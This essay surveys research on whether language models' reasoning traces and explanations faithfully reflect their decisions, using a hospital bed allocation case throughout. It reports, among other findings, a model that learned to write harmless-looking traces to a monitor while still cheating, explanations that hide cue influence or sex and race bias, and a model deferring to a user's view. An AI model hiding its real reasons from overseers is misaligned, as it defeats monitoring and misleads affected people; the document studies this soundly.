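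Difficult cases probably explain much of this. When one model re-checked a case, the others usually did too, so something in the story seems to prompt it. Doctors also reconsider more often when a decision is close, but that doesn't mean reconsidering makes their decisions worse. The researchers criticize one model, QwQ-32B, more strongly, calling its reasoning performative. It repeatedly wrote "but wait", went through the alternatives again, and had the least stable verdicts of the reasoning models they tested. Counting such passages can't show whether any of them changed a verdict. Testing that would require stopping the trace just before the model reconsiders, having it answer many times from there, and comparing those answers with the ones it gives after the passage, as Du and colleagues did in mathematics.

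The study also found that asking for the explanation before the verdict can change the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four ordinary models to explain first, 22.8% of their verdicts on the original stories differed from those they gave when the verdict came first. Repeating an identical prompt changed only about 8% of verdicts. So the hospital may change who gets the bed by asking for reasons before the decision.

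### What an incomplete trace is still good for

A trace that leaves out one influence may be right about the others. If the hospital's system considered both survival and age, a trace that mentions only survival is incomplete, but survival still mattered. Barez and colleagues similarly regard the reply about carrying the one when adding 36 and 59 as incomplete rather than false, and think such reports can be useful if researchers check them. They regard a trace that defends an answer taken from a hint as actively misleading. The hospital would have to find out which kind of trace it had, for example by checking whether survival makes any difference when the patients are the same age.

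Traces also tend to be more reliable when the model needs them to do the task. A model that can't solve a problem in one go has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text is part of the computation. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues found that traces for harder sets of mathematics problems were more likely to contain a step that mattered. Some harmful plans also require written reasoning, which gives a monitor a chance to notice them. Barez and colleagues accept that traces have helped researchers catch models cheating on programming tasks. Even incomplete traces can serve that purpose if they reveal the bad intention often enough.

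This reply helps less with the choice between Ana and Ben. A model can compare 80% with 60% without writing anything down. It would need a written trace more if it had to rank twenty patients by expected years of life, and the hospital could be more confident in that arithmetic. But the decision to rank patients by years might involve no written reasoning, and Ben's family would most want that decision explained.

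Models may also be getting better at mentioning the cues that influence their answers. James Chua and Owain Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models. According to Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time in those tests, against 7% for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. But training can also make traces less faithful. When researchers at OpenAI rewarded a model for traces that looked harmless to a monitor, it learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to cheat. Similarly, a hospital that trained its system to stop mentioning age could end up with one that still used age without mentioning it.

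People also leave out influences when they explain their decisions, as the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment apparently did. Barez and colleagues still expect more of a language model, because developers can inspect its internals in ways that would be wrong or impossible with a person, and because training can teach it to hide its reasons. Both are good reasons to test a model's written reasoning before relying on it.

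Outsiders often can't run these tests, however, because some providers show only a summary of the trace or return it encrypted. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had to leave OpenAI's o3-mini out of their analysis of re-checking for this reason. Tests that cut or corrupt the trace require access to it, and if a summary doesn't mention a cue, outsiders can't tell whether the full trace did. Even full access may become less useful, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's traces had become less informative to monitors.

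A hospital that wants to test a system's reasoning should therefore ask, before buying the system, whether the provider will let it read and edit the full trace. If the provider refuses, the hospital can still change the figures in Ana's and Ben's files and see whether the decision changes as the stated reason implies.

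## Whether an explanation predicts the next choice

Ben's family can't inspect the hospital's system, but they can ask whether its explanation would help anyone predict what the system would do if a number in Ana's file changed. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how well an explanation helps people make such predictions.

A prediction can be correct without any help from the explanation. If Ana's chance rose from 80% to 85%, anyone who knew that the system had chosen her before would expect it to choose her again. A fair test therefore has to measure how much better people or programs predict with the explanation than without it.

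### Measuring what an explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had an observer, itself a language model, predict another model's decisions in altered cases. The observer always saw the original case, the decision and the altered case. It made one prediction with only this information and another after also reading the model's explanation of the original decision. Mayne and colleagues then calculated the normalized simulatability gain:

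gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose the observer is right in 70% of cases without the explanation and 78% with it. The observer has improved by 8 points out of a possible 30, so the normalized gain is 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 27%. An improvement from 90% to 98% is also 8 points, but the normalized gain is 80% because the explanation removed most of the remaining errors. If the explanation makes the observer's predictions worse, the gain is negative.

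Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of original and altered cases from seven datasets. In six, the model had to make a two-way prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. The seventh, Moral Machine, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. For the first six, the researchers paired records that differed in at most two features. Some earlier researchers had instead inserted random words into questions, which can produce irrelevant or nonsensical altered cases.

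Every model's explanations helped the observers on average. The normalized gain ranged from 11% for the smallest model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of about 35%. These figures don't measure how good the decisions were. Gemma 3 4B had the most useful explanations, but it was right only about 53% of the time on the six tasks with known answers.

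In one example where the method worked, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had been there less than two years, while Claude's emphasised her low salary for someone of her age and education. In the altered case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other's. Because the models had agreed about the first case, an observer could have foreseen their disagreement about the second only from their reasons.

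### Where the improvement comes from

Most of the improvement didn't depend on the model's own explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families of models, the substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the original gain. Perhaps any competent account of why someone might give an answer helps an observer predict the next one, much as outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study could guess how people would judge an applicant's intelligence.

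The models' own explanations still did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't write a reasoning trace, so access to a trace can't be the whole explanation. This is evidence of self-knowledge, but self-knowledge would explain only a small part of the improvement.

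Observers tended to expect a decision to change when the case changed slightly, and explanations also reduced this tendency. In cases where the decision stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. An observer could improve in this way by learning that a model was firm in its view, without learning exactly what the view depended on.

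Explanations helped the stronger observer less. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and 84.2% with them, while the weaker Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%. Their normalized gains were about 23% and 34%. The score therefore depends on the observer reading the explanation as well as the model that wrote it. Ben's family would want to know how much an explanation helps a person.

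Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as models. They took 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and altered each in seven ways. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" Participants guessed how a "robot" would answer the altered question, with and without seeing the robot's explanation, and were told not to give their own opinion. The explanations helped both human and model observers predict the answers, but how much and how consistently they helped depended strongly on how the questions had been altered and how capable the observer was.

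Hong and Roth also compared step-by-step reasoning with explanations written after the answer. The later explanations were slightly more useful to model observers. They raised the weaker observer's accuracy by an average of 31.5 points, compared with 30.2 for step-by-step reasoning, and the stronger observer's by 15.6 points, compared with 14.9. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models gave to users were more useful for prediction than their reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long. An observer may struggle to find the important part of a long trace. So an explanation written after a decision can help someone predict the next one. A hospital whose provider hides the trace can still test the explanation it gets.

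Hong and Roth's questions were factual, however. Someone who reads a model's statement that penguins can't fly can often predict its answer to a related question, but predicting how a model will weigh one person's life against another's is harder.

### Explanations of moral choices

Moral Machine had the lowest average normalized gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%. The highest was 42.8%, for predicting diabetes. Some models' explanations of their moral choices made an observer's predictions less accurate. Gemma 3 12B had a normalized gain of −30.4%, which would reduce an observer's accuracy from 70% to about 61%. The other Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models also had negative gains.

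The result doesn't establish that models explain moral choices less faithfully in general. The researchers constructed the altered dilemmas differently, keeping the same kinds of people but changing how many of each there were. They warn that the datasets also differ in difficulty and other ways, so it is hard to say why the scores differ. But their method also produced low scores on a dataset about social stereotypes, 9.4% for one model and 2.9% for another. If a model's explanations help a hospital predict its diagnoses, the hospital should hesitate to assume they will help as much in predicting its choice between Ana and Ben.

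GPT-5.2's answers to one pair of dilemmas illustrate the problem. In one, a car could either stay on course and hit a barrier, killing its four occupants (two male doctors, a male executive and another man), or swerve and kill four pedestrians crossing against a red signal (two female doctors, a female executive and another woman). GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course. It explained that swerving would actively redirect the car into people who were not in its path, and that staying on course was generally preferable.

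The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. GPT-5.2 had justified continuing by objecting to swerving, so it should have continued again if it was following that principle. Instead, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 also swerved, although it had objected to swerving on the principle of "not taking active measures to cause direct harm". Mayne and colleagues attribute part of that phrase to GPT-5.2 in their main discussion, but the transcripts show that it came from Claude.

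Only the victims' sexes changed, and both models spared the women each time. That suggests a preference for saving women, which neither explanation mentioned. But each model answered each version only once, and a model that rates two options nearly equally might choose differently when asked again. Ruling this out would require giving each model both dilemmas many times. The researchers repeatedly sampled two other models in this way. They found that even an observer who always knew a model's most likely answer would have reached normalized gains of only 78% and 91%, because the models' answers sometimes varied. The actual gains were about 35%, so randomness explained only a minority of the shortfall.

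The scoring also works poorly for honest answers about close cases. In another dilemma, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because it had to pick one. That explanation might have been accurate, but it couldn't help an observer predict the next choice. The same would be true if a hospital tossed a coin between two patients and said so. To assess such explanations, the test would have to compare the predicted frequency of each choice with the actual frequency.

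Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers wrongly predict what the model will do next after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is somewhat too strong, since the observers might have been wrong without the explanation too, but a reader who trusted these explanations would still have made the wrong prediction.

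### Finding the fact that mattered

In one case where the explanation misled observers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a woman would earn more than $50,000 in 1994, mainly because she was an executive. The record described her as white and never married. When given an otherwise identical record of a black, divorced woman, Claude predicted that she would earn less. Its explanation had discussed the pay gap between men and women but hadn't mentioned race or marital status. The observers wrongly expected Claude's prediction to stay the same because the woman's occupation hadn't changed.

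Because two facts changed together, the example can't show whether race, marital status or the combination made the difference. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues instead used a language model to identify the concepts in a question, changed them one at a time, and estimated how much each affected the answer. They then compared the concepts that affected the answer with those that the tested model's explanations implied were influential. In some cases, the explanations hid the influence of social bias. Their method would help someone find out whether age counted separately from survival in the case of Ana and Ben.

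However, changing one fact at a time can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to medical records, one altered patient was in her thirties but had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's response to such a patient may reveal little about how it treats real ones. Some considerations also matter only in combination with others, as age does in a system that uses it only to break ties. The hospital would learn most by changing facts both separately and together, and discarding cases that couldn't occur.

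The two studies also give different impressions of where explanations go wrong. Matton and colleagues found that explanations were less faithful on ethical questions. Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations of income predictions were more common after changes in education and occupation, but not after changes in race, sex or age. They conclude that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use relevant facts, and aren't generally trying to conceal bias. That may be right on average, but an average can hide the failures people most want to find, as the case of the black executive shows.

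### General principles and particular choices

A person could also ask a model for its principles before giving it any cases. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote 23 general questions, paired each with a set of concrete choices, and asked every general question in ten wordings.

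In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It said that a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians even if it would hit one other person, but not if it would hit two. Swerving would still have meant three fewer deaths, and Gu and colleagues count the second answer as a departure from the model's stated principle.

This is a little unfair to the model, because it had agreed only to sacrifice one person for five. Someone could hold that killing is permissible when it saves five times as many people but not when it saves two and a half times as many. GPT-4.1's explanation was worse than its choice. The reason it gave was that swerving would actively harm two people not otherwise at risk. But the one person in the earlier case was not otherwise at risk either, so by Lipton's test this reason can't explain why the model treated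 the cases differently. An observer who read it would expect the model to refuse to swerve in both cases.

In other examples, the general question is further from the choice. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose partners, and it said yes. As "Peter", it then chose a very attractive woman over a richer one, but as "Kate" it chose a richer man over a very attractive one. It defended Kate's choice by citing compatibility and stability and never mentioned her sex, though that was the relevant difference between the two cases. But the general question was about how people behave, so the model hadn't stated a principle of its own to break.

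Gu and colleagues measure the gap as the absolute difference between the probability that a model favours a principle in general and the probability that it follows the principle in concrete cases. If a model endorsed a principle in 90% of wordings and followed it in 60% of cases, the gap would be 0.3. The average gap over all questions was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. For moral dilemmas, it was 0.241 for GPT-4.1 and 0.423 for Gemini, but these averages come from only four general questions. They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence and inferred from it that GPT-4.1's internal reasoning shifted more than Gemini's. That doesn't follow, because they calculated both measures from the models' answers.

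They had to leave out a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions, even though it did choose in concrete cases. Some of the gap may therefore come from forcing models to pick a side. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility with 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, two at a time, and gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflicted. They ranked the values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

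When models had to choose a side every time, the correlation between their stated ranking of values and their choices in dilemmas varied widely from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in general, but still made them choose in the dilemmas. For Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because its ranking now relied only on comparisons where it had volunteered a preference, and those preferences predicted its choices better.

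When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many gave neutral answers most of the time, and the researchers discarded these before ranking the values, so the remaining choices were often too few to produce a stable order. The low correlations therefore don't show that these models had abandoned their values. The method also doesn't count a model as consistent when it answers "depends" both in general and in a dilemma, although those answers don't contradict each other.

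The hospital should therefore allow "no clear preference" as an answer when its system compares two kinds of patient, and record how often the system gives it. It will also need to make the system choose when only one bed is free. If the system rates age and survival as equally important but nearly always chooses by age, the forced choices reveal a preference that the neutral answer concealed. Showing the system its own stated priorities may not bring its choices closer to them. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's ranking of the values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas, its choices often matched the ranking less well.

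### When the justification and the action seem not to match

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* looks for a mismatch within a single response. The researchers gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the case of Heinz and the drug, and collected more than 600 answers. Another model sorted the justifications into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which range from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to universal principles. That model put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, whereas most adults' reasoning falls lower.

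The models' justifications were usually consistent with their actions, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models repeatedly gave justifications from the top two stages for actions that seemed to belong to stage 3 or 4. This gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for the largest models trained to reason. The researchers call it moral decoupling and think that training has taught these models to talk about morality in a way that has little to do with how they choose.

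It is hard to assign an action to a stage, because people at any stage might say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. Kohlberg therefore classified people by their reasons. Someone can refuse to steal out of fear of prison or out of respect for a principle that everyone could accept. If a model appeals to human dignity and then tells Heinz not to steal, its argument may be poor, but the choice alone doesn't show a lower stage of reasoning. The swerving car case is better evidence of a mismatch, because the principle GPT-5.2 stated ruled out its second choice.

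Six famous dilemmas are also a narrow test, since the models' training data probably included many discussions of them. The researchers used three different models as judges, whose average ratings were close, but averages can match even when ratings of individual answers differ. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may rate answers higher for the same lofty language they were supposed to assess, and that future work should compare the judges with people.

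Even if the judges were right, their finding would matter mainly because the justifications were so similar. If a model talks about rights and dignity whatever it chooses, an observer can't use that talk to predict its next choice. Hearing "We respect the dignity of both patients" wouldn't help Ben's family either.

### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can check a model's stated reasons directly if they trained those reasons into it. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights. A model might learn to give natural light twice as much weight as quiet surroundings when choosing a flat. The researchers then asked the models how much each attribute mattered. Their answers were somewhat accurate, and became more accurate after training on reports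 about other choices. The improvement extended to choices the researchers hadn't trained them to make.

This resembles Morris and colleagues' experiment on how people choose homes, but Plunkett and colleagues installed the weights themselves rather than estimating them from choices alone. They therefore have better evidence that the reports described something that guided the decisions. Models may not report as well on preferences that they picked up from ordinary training and that nobody has written down. A model also has less reason to offer a respectable explanation when choosing a flat than when choosing between patients.

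For most decisions nobody knows the true weights. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead use a model's behaviour in altered cases as the standard. A second model reads the first one's reasoning trace and predicts its answer to an altered question. If the prediction is right, training makes that kind of trace more likely. If it is wrong, the first model tries to rewrite its trace so that the second can predict correctly, and training then favours the rewritten version.

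The method worked well with planted cues, such as a user's remark about which answer is right. Hase and Potts used a score that combines how often an observer detects a cue's influence with how often it correctly finds none. Training raised this score by about 35 points. In a set of logic problems, the observer's detection rate for answers changed by a cue rose from 12% to 87%, with few false alarms.

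In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman ate a doughnut her husband had been saving for breakfast. The model had to say whether this was morally unacceptable, and the user said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned the user's view in its trace, but it justified answering no by saying the act was minor and didn't acknowledge that the view had influenced it. After training, it first wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and unacceptable, then that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered no. Its reasoning was more informative, but it still deferred to the user. Hase and Potts intended this, because they wanted the model to disclose whatever influenced it, whether or not it should have been influenced by it. A hospital would need further training or a new rule to stop the influence itself.

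The observer's accuracy improved much less, by about 2 points, when the altered cases were more varied, for example when a question about one thing became a similar question about another. The results for moral questions were mixed. On questions about justice, the benefit of reading the trace doubled from 1.5 to 3 points. On everyday moral judgments, accuracy rose just as much for an observer who saw only the answers, so the model had become more predictable without its reasoning becoming more informative.

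Training on either planted cues or the more varied cases didn't help with the other. Training on planted cues also did little when the cue warned against an answer instead of recommending one, raising the score only from 53% to 57%. So a hospital could train its system to report when a consultant's opinion has influenced it, and still learn nothing new about how the system weighs age. The hospital would have to train and test the system on the kinds of influence it was worried about, and it can't list them all in advance.

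### Why prediction is not proof

A false explanation can predict decisions well if it happens to agree with the real reason in most cases. Suppose the hospital's system chooses the patient who stands to gain more expected years of life but says that it chooses whoever is more likely to survive. A tester writes 100 altered cases, and in 90 of them the same patient comes out ahead on both measures. An observer who believes the explanation will be right 90 times. If the observer would have been right 70 times without it, the normalized gain is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 67%, far higher than any model's average in Mayne and colleagues' study.

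All ten errors would occur in cases where survival and years of life favour different patients, so the tester could learn much more about the real reason by choosing such cases deliberately. Altered cases chosen at random are better for estimating how well someone will predict the system's ordinary decisions.

An explanation may predict every decision a system makes without describing how the system reached them. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers by carrying the one, and left out the lookup table it used. Anyone who believed this explanation could still have predicted the model's answer to every sum it got right. Similarly, two systems could make the same choice for every pair of patients even if one compared the patients' figures and the other compared the patients with ones it remembered from training.

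Training against this test widens the gap, because it rewards traces that make the model predictable, whether or not the reasoning in them produced the answer. In Hase and Potts's method, a model is given the cue its trace needs to mention and rewrites the trace, which is good enough if the observer then predicts correctly. The model may learn to forecast its own behaviour from what it tends to do, as a colleague could. Such a forecast would be valuable, but the hospital would still need to look inside the system, or at least edit its trace, to learn whether the stated reasoning affected the choice.

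A prediction can fail even when the explanation is true. The observer may have misunderstood the explanation, or the altered case may have introduced something the original explanation didn't need to mention, such as a patient's refusal of intensive care. Mayne and colleagues limit this problem by keeping the altered cases close to the originals. In one of their experiments, the normalized gain fell steadily as the cases became less similar.

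How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A hospital planning its beds needs to know which patients the system will turn away, and an explanation that predicts this is useful even if it describes the wrong mechanism. But Ben's family want to know whether his age counted against him. If younger patients are nearly always the ones more likely to survive, the hospital could predict almost every decision correctly and still be unable to tell the family whether it did.

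## Whether an argument can be graded when the right answer is disputed

An explanation can predict the hospital system's next decision, and even accurately describe how the system reached the last one, and still be a bad argument. Nobody can grade the argument for choosing Ana by comparing it with a correct answer, as a teacher grades arithmetic, because doctors who know all the figures still disagree about whether her additional years should count.

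### The trouble with an answer key

Most researchers have graded against a reference answer, even though the right answer may be disputed. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared them with a reference answer, such as the judgments of paid online workers or an expert. Only 33 (48%) asked models for justifications, and 27 (39%) assessed the quality of their reasoning. Ten (15%) considered whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable limits whether or not it matched a particular answer.

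Snoswell and colleagues object that, outside extreme cases, there are no agreed answers to grade against. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so researchers have to combine their judgments, and different methods of combining them give different results. The combined judgments may even contradict each other. Suppose three doctors consider the case of Ana and Ben.

| | May years of life count? | If they count, do they outweigh Ben's larger gain? | Who should get the bed? |
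|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | Yes | Yes | Ana |
| Second doctor | Yes | No | Ben |
| Third doctor | No | Yes | Ben |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Ben |

The majority is inconsistent even though each doctor is consistent. A model would have to choose Ben to match the majority's verdict, but Ana to follow the majority's reasons.

Even when people agree, matching their answers is different from reasoning well. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares such matching to predicting how people will answer mathematical questions. A program that predicted their answers perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

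Snoswell and colleagues would rather hold a model to the standards that people in a diverse society apply to one another. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should give adequate reasons for them, treat morally similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. People could then predict how the model would respond to different reasons, and cooperate with it without sharing its views. Snoswell and colleagues also want a model's justifications to explain its verdicts accurately, but none of the 69 papers had tested for that.

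Their proposal doesn't remove the disagreement, because someone still has to decide which reasons are adequate. But people who dispute the right answer can often agree that some arguments are bad. Doctors on both sides of the dispute about years would reject an argument that misstated Ben's chances, or one that favoured Ana because her family had donated to the hospital.

### Marking against a list

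A rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, and how much each item is worth. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write rubrics for the 1,000 dilemmas in *MoReBench*. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others an AI system must act, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

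Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful to the answer. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one should score 100, and one that does the reverse should score 0. Between these, the score is in effect the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

Suppose a rubric for the hospital case gives 3 points for mentioning Ben's larger gain, 2 for explaining why years should or shouldn't count, and 2 for saying what to tell the losing family. Advising staff to hide the reason has a weight of −3, so an answer earns 3 points by not advising it. An answer that only mentions Ben's gain and avoids that advice earns 6 of the 10 available points, for a score of 60. An argument for either patient could score 100.

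Chiu and colleagues checked whether their rubrics favoured one conclusion. Experts wrote two groups of high-quality answers to 30 dilemmas. For each dilemma, the researchers randomly chose which conclusion the first group would defend, and the second group defended the other. The groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. But if each rubric favoured its author's own verdict, the favoured answer would sometimes be in one group and sometimes in the other, leaving the averages much the same. The researchers would have to look at the gap within each dilemma to detect this bias.

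They then used the rubrics to grade the reasoning traces of 14 models. The table gives the average share of criteria the models satisfied, with an invented hospital example for each kind of criterion.

| Kind of criterion | Example | Average satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | Mentions that the bed would help Ben more than Ana | 52.7% |
| Clear reasoning | States how many years each patient might live | 53.6% |
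| Logical reasoning | Explains how those years weigh against Ben's larger gain | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Says what the hospital should do next | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Doesn't suggest altering a patient's file | 81.1% |

The paper's text gives lower averages, including 41.5% for logical reasoning, but the figures it lists for the individual models average 47.9%. By either figure, the models did worst at explaining how competing considerations fit together, which is the part of the argument Ben's family would most want to hear.

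A longer trace has more chances to satisfy a criterion. Chiu and colleagues compared models of different sizes in five families, and the largest model did not score highest in any of them. When they adjusted the scores so that an answer twice as long needed twice the original score to rank equally, the largest model came first in four of the five. The adjustment discourages padding, but it also penalises an answer that is long because the case is complicated.

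In a separate set of 150 examples, the experts wrote each rubric from the standpoint of a single moral theory. Models averaged 65.9% when reasoning as Kantians and 64.8% as utilitarians, but 56.7% under David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. This approach avoids much of the dispute, since a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree on what makes a good Kantian argument, but the hospital would still have to choose a theory.

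### Finding the facts that matter

The usual summary of Ana and Ben's case gives two ages and six figures about survival, all arguably relevant. A real patient's file also contains details such as the name of a family doctor, a food allergy and a note about visiting hours. Snoswell and colleagues complain that testers who supply only the important facts do 99% of a model's work for it. By their count, only one of the 69 papers required a model to pick out the relevant facts from raw information.

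Kilov and colleagues tried to measure this ability. They asked members of the public and six models to identify the morally relevant features of a story, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgment and list what other information they would need. Several hundred other people then compared the answers in pairs.

In the first experiment, which used 12 published dilemmas, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The second used 12 unpublished stories that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. Three of the models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. The researchers' estimates imply that people would prefer its answers on this task to the public's about 41% of the time, compared with 53% in the first experiment.

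Irrelevant details may not be the full explanation, because the published dilemmas may have been in the models' training data, whereas the stories in the second experiment were new. Testing the same new stories with and without the irrelevant details would separate the two effects. Kilov and colleagues also selected the best human answer to each story but used each model's first answer, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical person would give. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

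Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment. Perhaps their training adds little in everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the people comparing the answers, who weren't chosen for expertise, didn't value what it adds. On average, 73% of these judges agreed on which of two answers was better. Eight people choosing at random would produce an average majority of about 64%, so the judges agreed modestly more than chance would predict.

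### Whether the marks were too low

Seth Lazar, who co-wrote both of these critical papers, and Menghang Zhu later argued in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. They asked models to write their own rubrics. The rubrics from three leading models covered most of the points the philosophers had listed, although the same models' ordinary answers scored only 68 to 72. The gap was wider for four small models, whose rubrics covered 81% to 86% of the philosophers' points while their answers scored 53 to 58.

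Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify many considerations that they leave out of their answers, and that a good answer needn't include them all. That is a fair criticism of the original scores. But listing considerations is easier than answering, because it doesn't require weighing them against one another.

Zhu and Lazar also blame the rubrics. The experts were told that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, but many criteria were narrower. One required an answer to point out that refusing medication would leave a therapist with no clear way forward. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas and rewrite those that failed this standard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The rewritten therapist criterion only required an answer to address the practical implications of refusing medication, including for future care. The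 two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Easier criteria were bound to raise scores. After the changes, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but it might also mean that the new criteria no longer separate good answers from mediocre ones. Chiu and colleagues' experts deliberately wrote some poor or middling answers, which the original rubrics distinguished from the good ones. Marking those answers again with the revised rubrics would help settle the question.

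Zhu and Lazar rightly say that a score of 60% means little without knowing how people would do on the same task. The experts' answers provide a rough comparison. Their best work, at about 500 words per dilemma, averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The published formula appears to run from −1 to 1, and if so, those scores correspond to about three-quarters of the available weight. Either way, skilled people writing at that length fell well short of full marks, so a model that scores 70 is not necessarily reasoning badly.

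Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics can't show whether an argument is free of fallacies or whether its recommendation follows from the rest of the argument. Their results concern tidy dilemmas written for a test, so they don't conflict with Kilov and colleagues' finding about irrelevant details.

### Checking each step

Another approach is to ask whether each step of an argument follows from the one before. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) divides moral arguments into two steps, from a general value to a rule for the situation, and from that rule to a judgment about an action. In one example, a doctor considers helping a terminally ill patient to die. The argument starts from the value of sanctity, derives the rule that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life, and concludes that helping the patient to die would break that rule. Someone who supports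 assisted dying can still agree that the conclusion follows from the rule.

Markers agreed fairly well on these steps, at 0.68 for the first and 0.70 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But in a harder case, the dispute may arise again in the first step. One doctor might think fairness requires the hospital to favour Ana because she has had fewer years of life, while another might think it requires a coin toss. Both rules have some connection with fairness, and a marker's own view may affect which derivation seems convincing.

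Galatolo and colleagues also trained a program to grade the steps that models wrote for themselves. It matched the human verdict on 75% of the test examples for each step. It then rated 98% of Gemma 3 12B's judgments about actions as correct. A program that is wrong a quarter of the time can't establish a figure that high, but it may still help to rank models.

### Questions that belong to the argument

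A rubric lists the points its author considered important, even if the argument being graded takes a different route. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Daan Henselmans, Derck Prinzhorn and Arno Libert instead choose questions to fit the argument. They use a catalogue by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno of common patterns of argument, called argumentation schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions that anyone who argues that way should be able to answer.

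In their test, a model gives its verdict on a dilemma. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote beforehand from the justification it presents to the reader, and test both texts the same way. A second model acts as a judge and identifies the scheme that best fits the text, usually from a list of 13 that includes arguments from analogy, from consequences and from an established rule. The judge then rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma, and the first model answers them.

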